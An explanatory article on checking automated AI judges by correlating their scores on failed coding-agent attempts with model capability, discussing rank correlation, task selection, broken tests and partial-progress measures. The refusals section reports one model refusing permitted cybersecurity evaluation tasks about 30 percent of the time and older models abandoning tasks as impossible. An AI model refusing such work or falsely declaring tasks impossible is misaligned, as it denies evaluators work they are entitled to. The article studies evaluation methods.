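# Validating an automated grader by correlating its scores on failed attempts with model capability

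## What the check is and why evaluators use it

AI developers and independent evaluators measure language models by giving them tasks and grading the results. An arithmetic problem with one right answer is easy to grade, but a piece of software or a research plan takes a skilled reader. Skilled readers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model, called a *judge* or automated grader. Each *attempt* it grades is one model's complete output on one task, which may be a few lines of text or many hours' work by an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files on its own).

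Judges make mistakes, so an evaluator who relies on one needs evidence of how good it is. That evidence usually comes from tasks that also have a more trustworthy *verifier*, which is the test suite, answer key or expert whose verdict decides whether an attempt succeeded. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues use the word more broadly in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), for any procedure that scores a candidate solution, including a judge. A *failed attempt* is one that the verifier marked unsuccessful. Technical faults in the evaluator's own setup don't count. Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, which covers marking in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, separates a model's wrong answers from API errors, container failures and bugs in the scoring code.

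One way to test a judge uses only the failed attempts. It starts from a premise about the models: a stronger model's failures should, on average, come closer to success than a weaker model's. If the judge's scores track closeness to success, then averaging them model by model should put the models in roughly the order of their capability. The procedure has six steps:

1. Several models attempt a set of tasks.
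2. The verifier marks every attempt, and the evaluator sets the successes aside.
3. The judge scores each failed attempt, with no information about which model produced it.
4. The evaluator averages the scores for each model. The average is that model's *mean failure score*.
5. The evaluator ranks the models by mean failure score, and ranks them again by a *capability measure*, which is some quantity obtained without the judge, such as a solve rate (the share of tasks a model completes) or an index built from many benchmarks.
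6. The evaluator computes a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two orderings agree.

The check has no settled name. Faros, a company that sells software for managing the use of coding models, described it on its website for six models and about 500 patches (proposed code changes). Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), also at Faros, then applied it to fifteen coding systems and 3,606 failed patches in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They found that ranking the systems by their scores on failed patches closely matched ranking them by capability. In their method, an agent explores the code and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for the task. The judge then marks each criterion for a given patch, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Faros's product depends on this kind of judge, so replication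 by another group would be valuable.

### Why look at failures

Solve rates stop being useful when tasks are very hard. Suppose three models each try 50 tasks and solve none, none and one. Nobody could rank the models on those numbers, though one may have come close 40 times and another may have produced nothing of value. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model tested could solve any of the largest tasks, so they all tie at zero on those tasks. Yet when models fail on MirrorCode, they typically still pass 90 percent or more of the tests.

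Other benchmarks show the same loss of information. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of tests for research agents, attempts that earned a reward of zero still passed between 52 and 66 percent of their test cases on average. In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, Faros sorted 152 patches by why they had failed a coding benchmark's tests. All of them had scored above the average for passing patches. Nearly half (47 percent) were near misses, with the right diagnosis and the right fix but an incidental fault such as a broken import. The benchmark gives such a patch the same zero as an empty file. Another 23 percent were valid solutions that the tests rejected for differing from the official one, so some recorded failures are grading errors. The percentages are rough because language models did the sorting.

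The check depends on stronger models failing closer to success, which none of this yet shows. Gerek and colleagues have some evidence for it that doesn't depend on the judge. They used individual test results to find failed patches that either made some of the target tests pass, or made all of them pass but broke something that had worked before. Such patches made up 3.8 percent of the weakest system's failures and 29.8 percent of the strongest system's.

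*Act As a Real Researcher* reports that the gap between an agent's partial-credit score and its all-or-nothing score was largest for weaker agents, and infers that a strong agent either solves the whole task or "misses cleanly". That would undermine the premise, but the inference looks weak. The gap is roughly the share of tasks an agent fails multiplied by the share of test cases its failures pass, so it shrinks whenever an agent fails less often. For example, if two agents both pass 55 percent of test cases on the tasks they fail, but one fails 60 percent of tasks and the other 40 percent, their gaps are 33 and 22 points.

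The check excludes successful attempts because they would make it too easy to pass. Suppose a judge gives every success 85 out of 100 and every failure 50, so it can't tell one failure from another. A model that solves 80 percent of its tasks would average 78, and a model that solves 20 percent would average 57. These averages would rank the models perfectly, even though they depend only on the solve rate. On failures alone, both models would average 50 and the apparent agreement would disappear. Gerek and colleagues give essentially this reason for restricting their comparison to failed patches.

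Evaluators mostly want judges for work that has no verifier. Gerek and colleagues want to compare coding agents on a company's own repositories, where tests may be missing or the environment needed to run them may be gone. They ran the check on a public benchmark because it has test results, and they hope to use the judge on repositories without them.

### A reproduction task given to 12 models

A small experiment shows how much partial progress a pass-or-fail verdict can hide. A researcher asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the paper's experiment, a small image classifier learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then argue over an image, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels until the classifier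 has six and picks a winner. The players choose pixels using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game before each move. A correct program must include both the trained classifier and the game.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation, collected three attempts from each model and counted how many requirements each attempt met. GPT-3's attempts went wrong almost immediately. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but then failed to train it on sparse pixels, or had the players move at random. GPT-4 still got neither part right, and GPT-4 Turbo used placeholder functions for the difficult parts. o1 was the first to implement a real tree search and debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the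 two opponents cooperate. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, and all three of GPT-5.6's attempts did.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before GPT-5. Pass-or-fail grading hides this rise because it counts almost every attempt before GPT-5 as a failure, so the ability seems to appear all at once.

The researcher counted requirements in this experiment and did not run the check, which would have meant averaging a judge's scores over failures and correlating them with a capability measure. The experiment also covered only one task and ordered the models by release date, which is a loose stand-in for capability. Still, its failures clearly differ in how far they got. It also suggests that a set of failures can be too poor to give information about the models that produced it, since the earliest attempts were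 so far from correct that a grader would have found little to distinguish them.

### Spearman's rank correlation

The usual way to compare the two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation, with the symbol ρ. The evaluator ranks the *n* models from 1 to *n* on each quantity, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and adds up the squares of the differences:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

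A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. A value near 0 means that a model's place in one ordering doesn't help predict its place in the other. *OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares two judges this way, explains that ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ranks instead of raw values. When two models tie, evaluators should use this calculation because the short formula assumes no ties.

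The six models in this table are invented. Rank 1 is the lowest value.

| Model | Capability | Mean failure score | Capability rank | Score rank | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 128 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 135 | 42 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 142 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 150 | 57 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 158 | 65 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Every difference is zero, so ρ = 1. If C and D exchange scores, so that C averages 50 and D averages 42, C moves up one place in the score ranking and D moves down one. This gives two differences of size 1, and their squares sum to 2. The denominator is 6 × (36 − 1) = 210, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. With six models and no ties, ρ cannot fall between 0.943 and 1, so the +0.94 that Faros reported for its six models corresponds to one pair of neighbouring models in the wrong order.

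The formula uses only ranks. If every mean failure score in the table were 20 points lower, the scores would run from 10 to 45 and ρ would still be 1. ρ therefore measures *order*, meaning which model scores higher, but not *level*, meaning where the scores lie on the scale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that a coefficient of +1 indicates a perfect match of rankings "even if the absolute score intervals differ". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medicine, advises readers to interpret correlation with experts separately from agreement with them, because a judge can keep the experts' order without assigning the same labels. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better can often use scores at the wrong level, but one who sets a pass mark needs the level to be right.

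### Reliability and validity

A judge is *reliable* if it gives the same attempt the same score when the evaluator runs it again, and *valid* if its scores measure what the evaluator intends. Reliability is much easier to test because it doesn't require a verifier.

Gerek and colleagues had their judge score 400 patches five times each, and the scores from different runs correlated at 0.985 on average. When they repeated the exercise with the same model set to reason longer before answering, the correlation was 0.964. But for 107 of the 400 patches, the average scores under the two settings differed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both settings produced consistent scores, yet at least one must have been wrong on those patches, and repeating the scoring doesn't show which.

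Other studies also suggest that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that changed only a text's wording and on edits that slightly changed its substance. Judges that held steady under rewording (0.945 on the study's scale) responded far less to changes of substance (0.319). *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, found that high consistency between runs often hides a severe bias towards answers in a particular position in the prompt.

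Running the judge on failed attempts and correlating its average scores with model capability tests what psychologists call criterion validity, which is agreement with an outside standard. The two judges in *OmniCoT* ranked five models identically on each metric (ρ = 1), but both were language models and might share a weakness. Solve rates are an outside standard because they come from running tests, so a judge's preference for a certain style of code can't affect them.

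The standard applies to models, however, not to single attempts. The largest run of the check reduces 3,606 scores to fifteen averages before comparing them with capability, and Gerek and colleagues state that their result does not establish the correct order of every pair of failed patches. The check also tests both the judge and the assumption that stronger models fail closer to success, so a low correlation might mean that the judge is poor or that the assumption is false for those tasks. A high one might mean that the judge responds to some other quality that stronger models have more of, such as polish. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) attributes a very similar pattern to judge error. Across 35 agents, it found that judges were more likely to accept failed patches from agents with higher solve rates. The judge can also be badly wrong about particular models even when the correlation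 across the whole pool is high. In Faros' *The effort halo*, a later audit of the company's judge, a model that solved 16 percent of the tasks got a higher mean failure score than one that solved 33 percent.

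## Choosing the failed attempts and averaging their scores

If $F_m$ is the set of attempts that model $m$ failed, $|F_m|$ is the number of them, and $s_a$ is the judge's score for attempt $a$, then the model's mean failure score is

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{|F_m|}\sum_{a \in F_m} s_a$$

One problem with $F_m$ is that it excludes the model's successes, so two models that tried the same tasks have averages over different tasks. Another is that the verifier sometimes fails good work, which adds it to the set, or passes bad work, which leaves it out. The set also includes attempts in which the model refused the task or ran out of time, and these may be weak evidence of how close it could have come.

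### Strong models fail mostly on hard tasks

Suppose two models each try 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, once each. The numbers are invented.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks failed | 80 | 10 |
| Mean score on those failures | 40 | 50 |
| Hard tasks failed | 100 | 90 |
| Mean score on those failures | 10 | 20 |
| Mean failure score | 23.3 | 23.0 |

The weak model's average is (80 × 40 + 100 × 10) / 180 = 23.3, and the strong model's is (10 × 50 + 90 × 20) / 100 = 23.0. The strong model's failures score 10 points higher on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall average is slightly lower. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because easy tasks make up 44 percent of the weak model's failures and only 10 percent of the strong model's. An evaluator who ranked the models by these averages would count the result against the judge, even though the judge's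 scores contain no error.

The effect lowers the correlation whenever failures on hard tasks earn less partial credit than failures on easy ones, which is probably the usual case. It can also raise the correlation. If the hard tasks are long and have many routine parts, a failed attempt may still complete most of the work, and the strong model's average would then rise because its failures are mostly on hard tasks. An evaluator can tell which case applies by comparing a single model's scores on failed attempts at easy and hard tasks.

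### Comparing models on the same tasks

The simplest remedy is to keep only the tasks that every model failed. Suppose the weak model in the example failed every task the strong model failed, and its scores on those tasks still averaged 40 on the easy ones and 10 on the hard ones. Over those 10 easy and 90 hard tasks, the weak model averages 13 and the strong model 23, so the 10-point gap reappears.

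This remedy discards a lot of data. The weak model loses 80 of its 180 failures, and with fifteen models in the pool, any one of them can remove a task by solving it. The remaining tasks are the hardest, and the weaker models may all tie near zero on them. Chance also affects which tasks remain. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The share of tasks solved in a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so repeating the experiment would leave a somewhat different set of common failures. Worst of all, every model fails a task whose faulty tests reject all correct solutions, so broken tasks make up a larger share of the tasks that remain.

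Another option is to run each model several times on every task, average its failures task by task, and then give every task equal weight:

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{t \in T_m} \bar{s}_{mt}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{mt}$ is the average score of model $m$'s failed attempts on task $t$, and $T_m$ is the set of tasks that it failed at least once. If both models failed all 200 tasks at least once, with the same scores as before, they would average 25 and 35. This requires extra runs, and some tasks may still have no failed attempts. A model that solves each easy task 90 percent of the time would have no failures in ten attempts on about 35 of the 100 easy tasks. With only one attempt per task, weighting tasks equally changes nothing, but the evaluator can give equal weight to each band of difficulty. That also yields 25 and 35, though half of the strong model's score then depends on ten attempts.

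A regression with task effects uses all the failures at once. The evaluator fits

$$s_{mt} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_t + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $\beta_t$ is how high failures on task $t$ tend to score, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s failures lie above or below those of other models on the same tasks, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is whatever remains. The evaluator then ranks the models by $\alpha_m$. In the example, the strong model's $\alpha$ comes out 10 points higher. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend a close relative, mixed-effects regression, for studying how an agent's behaviour relates to its success while controlling for the task and the model.

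The regression assumes that a model's advantage is the same on every task. If a strong model were 30 points ahead of a weak one on easy tasks and level with it on hard ones, its $\alpha$ would depend on how many easy and hard tasks both models had failed, since a task that only one of them failed adds nothing to the comparison. Still, for a pool of ten or more models, the regression is probably the best default, with the average over shared failures as a check.

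All of these remedies match the tasks, but keeping only failed attempts also skews the comparison within a single task. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts at one task follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the verifier passes everything above 80. A weak model averages 50 and a strong one averages 70. Removing the passing attempts lowers these averages to 47.2 and 59.8, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12.6. The strong model's average falls further because more of its attempts passed. It still scores higher in this invented example, but two models of similar strength become harder to separate, and reweighting the tasks cannot restore the difference.

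### Correct solutions among the failures

When tests reject a correct solution, a real success enters the failure set, and a good judge will give it a high score. Even if the tests wrongly reject the same share of every model's correct solutions, say one in ten, these successes will make up a larger share of a strong model's failure set, because a strong model produces more correct solutions and fewer real failures.

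| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tried | 100 | 100 |
| Correct solutions | 20 | 80 |
| Correct solutions that the tests reject | 2 | 8 |
| Recorded failures | 82 | 28 |
| Share of recorded failures that are correct | 2.4% | 28.6% |

If the judge gives 85 to every correct solution and 40 to every real failure, the mean failure scores are 41.1 and 52.9. This judge cannot tell one real failure from another, which is the ability the check looks for, and it still puts the models in the right order. In general, if a model solves a share $c$ of the tasks correctly and the tests reject a share $r$ of correct solutions, then

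$$\text{share of failures that are correct} = \frac{rc}{1 - c + rc}$$

which rises with $c$. So mislabelled failures bring back part of the free agreement that the evaluator removed by setting the successes aside.

OpenAI has published two audits of coding benchmarks that show how common such tests are. Each SWE-bench task comes with tests that the model never sees, taken from the change that fixed the bug in the real project. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and another team re-checked any fault they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't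 mention, so a valid solution that used a different name crashed at the import. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One such description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 138 audited tasks were the 27.6 percent of the benchmark that o3, an OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 runs, so they were not a random sample. If all the other tasks were sound, the roughly 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, but OpenAI did not audit the others. The skewed sample is still more relevant to the check than the whole benchmark, because most failed attempts come from tasks that models often fail.

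The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and only these received a close review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, audited the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. This range is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

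Models can sometimes pass a broken task. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3 percent, so if 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. But broken tasks could still make up a large part of the 19.7 percent it failed.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer wrong rejections on SWE-bench Verified. For its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the original projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch on only one issue (3.7 percent). The two results are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI looked only at tasks that models often failed, and counted those whose tests could reject correct work. METR counted issues on which the tests had actually rejected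 a patch that a maintainer would accept, and maintainers require more than working code. One in 27 is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 19 percent. METR notes that the sample is too small to estimate a separate rate for each model, and the check depends on how that rate differs between models.

Evidence that strong models suffer more from wrong labels is indirect. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark, partly by searching for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including database errors and answer keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy. Leaving those tasks out raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, where a task counts only if the agent succeeds every time. The average on the faulty tasks must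 therefore have been below 2 percent, and those tasks made up over 60 percent of the average agent's failures. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16 percent, and overly strict numerical tolerances that understated Claude Opus 4.5's on another by 17 percent. Both were leading models at the time, but evaluators may simply look harder at surprising scores from leading models.

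Memorisation has the opposite effect, because a model that has seen the official fix can satisfy unfair tests, and its correct solutions are then not counted as failures. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, along with the software release that had introduced it.

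Bad labels may not disturb the ranking of models enough for an evaluator to notice them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and repaired defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (ρ = 0.958). A capability ranking can therefore look sound even when the attempts labelled as failures include a lot of correct work.

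The practical response is to drop suspect tasks and recompute the correlation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a milder version, in which Epoch runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure. The judge under test should not choose which tasks to drop, because removing failures it scores highly would change the averages being tested. Other language models can help find faulty tasks, but people need to check their work. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 caught 92 percent of the tasks that researchers had found faulty, but the researchers considered a third of the tasks it flagged to be fine. Two teams of human reviewers also disagreed with each other on 9 of the 50 tasks.

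### Flawed work that passes the tests

Tests can also accept work that they should reject, which removes those attempts from the failure set. METR's study is mainly about this error. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written each one. Five models had written these patches for up to 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of those, so METR scaled the results to that baseline. After scaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

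The sets of failed attempts would be very different if maintainers, rather than tests, decided which patches failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. If maintainers rejected half of each model's passing patches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures would rise from 65 to about 80, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's would double from 32 to about 64. The added failures would all be patches that passed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, would gain more of them. Using the tests as the verifier therefore excludes many of the stronger model's best failures, which probably makes the correlation lower than it would be under the maintainers' standard.

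Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluator means by success. Maintainers rejected some patches because the fix didn't work or broke other code, which is a failure by any definition. They rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which matters only if the evaluator wants code that a project could merge. If the judge scores by one standard and the verifier sorts by the other, they will disagree even if both are accurate.

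METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller comparison, shows that failed and successful attempts can look similar. METR reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of which 11 had failed the projects' tests and 4 had passed. None was fit to merge as it stood. The core functionality was missing or wrong in all 11 failing patches and in 1 of the 4 passing ones. Other faults were about equally common in both groups. For instance, 73 percent of the failing patches and 75 percent of the passing ones had problems with formatting or types. A sample of 15 patches can only hint at this, but what separates failures from successes may be a small part of what a judge sees in a patch.

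### Refusals, tool faults and time-outs

Some failed attempts show little about a model's ability because the model hardly tried or could not work properly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model, labelled B4, refused the work in about 30 percent of its attempts. It typically entered its apology into the answer-submission tool repeatedly, and it used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring recorded all of these refusals as ordinary failures.

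Refusals like these can badly distort a mean failure score. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of its attempts, refuses 30 percent, and tries but fails on the remaining 30 percent. Half of its recorded failures are refusals. If the judge gives 40 to each real try and 0 to each refusal, the mean failure score is 20 instead of 40. B4 was the second newest of its developer's five models, so refusals could push a fairly strong model down the ranking and lower the correlation. Keeping only the tasks that no model solved could make the distortion worse. When UK AISI looked at ten such tasks, it found that B4 had barely used its programming tools on seven.

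Attempts where the model gave up are harder to classify. Three of the older models would start a task, then declare it impossible or ask the user for help, and stop using their tools. The newest model from each developer almost never did this. If a judge gives abandoned attempts low scores, the older models' averages fall and the correlation with capability rises. Persistence is arguably part of an agent's capability, which is a reason to include these attempts. But UK AISI thought different prompts might have kept the models working, and could not say whether they would then have solved more tasks.

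Faults in the tools and the environment are common too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of three benchmarks and found an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. The presence of a fault doesn't show that it caused the failure, so an evaluator shouldn't discard all of those attempts. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent went on to succeed. Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions from it, and the same comparison works for faults.

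Software defaults affect which attempts count as failures, without the evaluator noticing. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for its Inspect software, says that an attempt that reaches a limit on time, messages or tokens still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". UK AISI's *Handling Errors* says that an attempt that crashes gets no score. An attempt therefore enters the failure set if a command hangs until time runs out, but not if a lost network connection crashes it.

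Time-outs can't simply be excluded like crashes. In the cybersecurity study, an attempt ended only when the model submitted the right answer, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Every failed attempt had therefore reached one of those two limits, and excluding them all would leave nothing to average. It is better to set limits generous enough that they rarely decide the outcome. Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0 by running its tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Most of the remaining errors were refusals and answers that exceeded the permitted length. All the models also need the same set-up, since Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure alone can move scores by several percentage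 points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models.

Sorting the failures need not be expensive. UK AISI had a language model read 90 failed transcripts message by message for about £30 per question asked, though AISI only spot-checked the answers. The evaluator should set the exclusion rules before seeing the judge's scores, and report the correlation with and without the excluded attempts. The evaluator must also sort the failures before matching tasks, because refusals tend to cluster on particular tasks, and removing them after matching would change the mix of tasks behind each model's average.

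## What a judge's score on a failed attempt responds to

A mean failure score that rises with capability can count for or against a judge, depending on what the evaluator wants the scores to measure. If the score gives partial credit, a patch that fixes most of a bug should get more than one that fixes nothing. Stronger models should then average higher if their failures come closer to success. If the score instead estimates whether the attempt succeeded, every attempt that the verifier marked as failed should get zero. A rise with capability would then mean that the judge more often mistakes stronger models' failures for successes.

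Partial-credit scores and estimates of success can both run from 0 to 100, so they are easy to confuse. The weighted criteria of Gerek and colleagues produce the first kind, and a judge that predicts whether a patch will pass the tests produces the second. Asking a judge only how good a solution is could produce either.

### When the score estimates success

Suppose the judge answers only pass or fail, and the evaluator counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The mean failure score is then the judge's *false-pass rate*, the share of failed attempts that it accepts as successes. If a model truly solves a share $p$ of its tasks, the judge accepts every true success, and its false-pass rate for that model is $f$, the judge will report a solve rate of

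$$R = p + (1-p)f$$

This table applies the formula to two invented models.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solve rate | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Reported, if $f$ is 20% for both | 52% | 36% | 16 points |
| Reported, if $f$ is 30% for the stronger and 10% for the weaker | 58% | 28% | 30 points |
| Reported, if $f$ is 10% for the stronger and 30% for the weaker | 46% | 44% | 2 points |

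A false-pass rate that is the same for every model shrinks the reported gaps between them. A rate that rises with capability can widen them, and here it turns a true gap of 20 points into a reported gap of 30. Yet only the judge with the rising rate does well on the check, because its mean failure scores of 0.3 and 0.1 rank the models correctly. A perfect judge would give both models a mean failure score of zero, leaving nothing to correlate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also found that the false-pass rate rose with capability across its 35 agents. Task-specific rubrics can reduce false passes, but unless they remove them all, the evaluator still needs to know how the rate differs between models.

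A judge in Remeli and Hardt's *Correct Looks Better* (2026) seems to have had this fault to an extreme degree. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to mark answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without showing it the right answers. It marked 91.3 percent of the attempted answers as correct. The three most accurate models were right on 44.6 to 53.8 percent of the questions they attempted, but the judge marked only 1.2 to 2.2 percent of their answers as incorrect, so it must have accepted nearly all of their wrong answers. The three least accurate models were right on 4.4 to 10.9 percent, and the judge marked 7.6 to 21.6 percent of their answers as incorrect. Although the marks made models with about 50 percent accuracy look almost always right, they still ranked the 11 models fairly well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put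 in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The standard of zero is too strict for a judge that reports a probability. Reading a program often doesn't reveal whether it works, so even a well-calibrated judge will give some failures a positive score. Calibration requires only that, for example, 60 percent of the attempts scored at 60 succeed. Suppose that polished attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and rough ones 10 percent, and that the judge scores them at 60 and 10. A strong model whose attempts are 80 percent polished will solve half its tasks, and its failures will average 42. A weak model whose attempts are 20 percent polished will solve a fifth, and its failures will average 15. The strong model's failures score much higher even though the judge's probabilities are all correct. Averaged over all attempts, the scores are 50 and 20, which match the solve rates.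 The reported solve rates are distorted only if the evaluator turns the probabilities into verdicts. Passing every attempt that scores above 50, for example, would raise the strong model's reported solve rate to 80 percent and leave the weak model's at 20 percent.

Failures alone also can't show whether a judge recognises success. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, had Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, read 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench and score from 0 to 100 how likely each was to have failed. It returned 100 for 640 runs and 0 for the other 20. All 64 successful runs were among the 640, so every run that it cleared was in fact a failure. Its false-pass rate was only 20 in 596, or 3.4 percent, which would look excellent to an evaluator who saw only the failures. If $a$ is the share of true successes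 that a judge accepts, the general formula is

$$R = ap + (1-p)f$$

With $a = 0$, this judge would report a solve rate of 3 percent when the true rate was 9.7 percent.

Naagarajan and Streif also scored each run by the probability the judge assigned to its own verdict, which took 642 different values. By this score, a randomly chosen failure looked more like a failure than a randomly chosen success did in only 43 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. Counting the steps in each run gave 72 percent. The judge was one fairly small model with a simple prompt. The task was also hard to judge from a transcript, because success depended on the final state of a database and a successful run could end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger judges, but it shows why an evaluator should run the judge on some successes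 too.

### Three meanings of partial progress

An evaluator whose judge gives partial credit has to decide what counts as partial progress. The most common choice is the share of items met on a rubric, a list of things a good attempt should do. This is easy to apply, but the score depends on which items the rubric's author listed and how they are weighted. With equal weights, a program that meets 13 of 14 requirements gets 93 percent, even if the unmet requirement stops it from running.

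Another choice is to divide the task into ordered milestones and count how many the attempt completed. If $q_i$ is the chance of completing milestone $i$ after completing all the earlier ones, then an attempt that has completed $j$ of $k$ milestones will finish the task with probability

$$\prod_{i=j+1}^{k} q_i$$

Suppose a task has five milestones, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10 percent chance of completing the last. At the start, its chance of finishing is 6.6 percent. After four milestones it has earned 80 percent of the credit, but its chance of finishing has risen only to 10 percent. Milestone scoring also undervalues attempts that take a different route. An agent that has to fix five unrelated bugs can fix them in any order, so scoring it against a fixed sequence will miss some of its progress.

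The chance of eventual success can also serve as the measure itself. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a partly completed run as the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from that step with whatever budget it has left:

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{remaining budget}]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. In a failed run, $V$ starts at the agent's ordinary solve rate for the task and ends at zero.

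To measure it, Shen and colleagues ran an open-weight coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose 47 failed runs on tasks the agent solved in two to six of its eight tries. For each run, they rebuilt the state of the agent's computer at many steps, restarted the agent from there, and ran the project's tests on whatever it produced. This took an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

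In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The largest drop typically came 28 percent of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. At that point, the agent had usually just read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. Much of the work a judge sees in a failed run may therefore come after the agent has lost most of its chance of success, and a judge that rewards a thorough, well-written patch may be rewarding careful work based on a wrong diagnosis.

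Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read the runs and mark the first mistake in each. The set mixed 10 successful runs with the 47 failures, and the judges didn't know which were which. Two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were near-duplicates that agreed on 52 of the 57 runs. The next closest pair chose the same step in 21 runs, and three judges from different model generations all agreed on only 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer, working independently with the same pages and instructions, agreed on 15 of 30 failed runs. The two GPT-6 judges marked a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, and in all 10 successful runs from a second, weaker agent.

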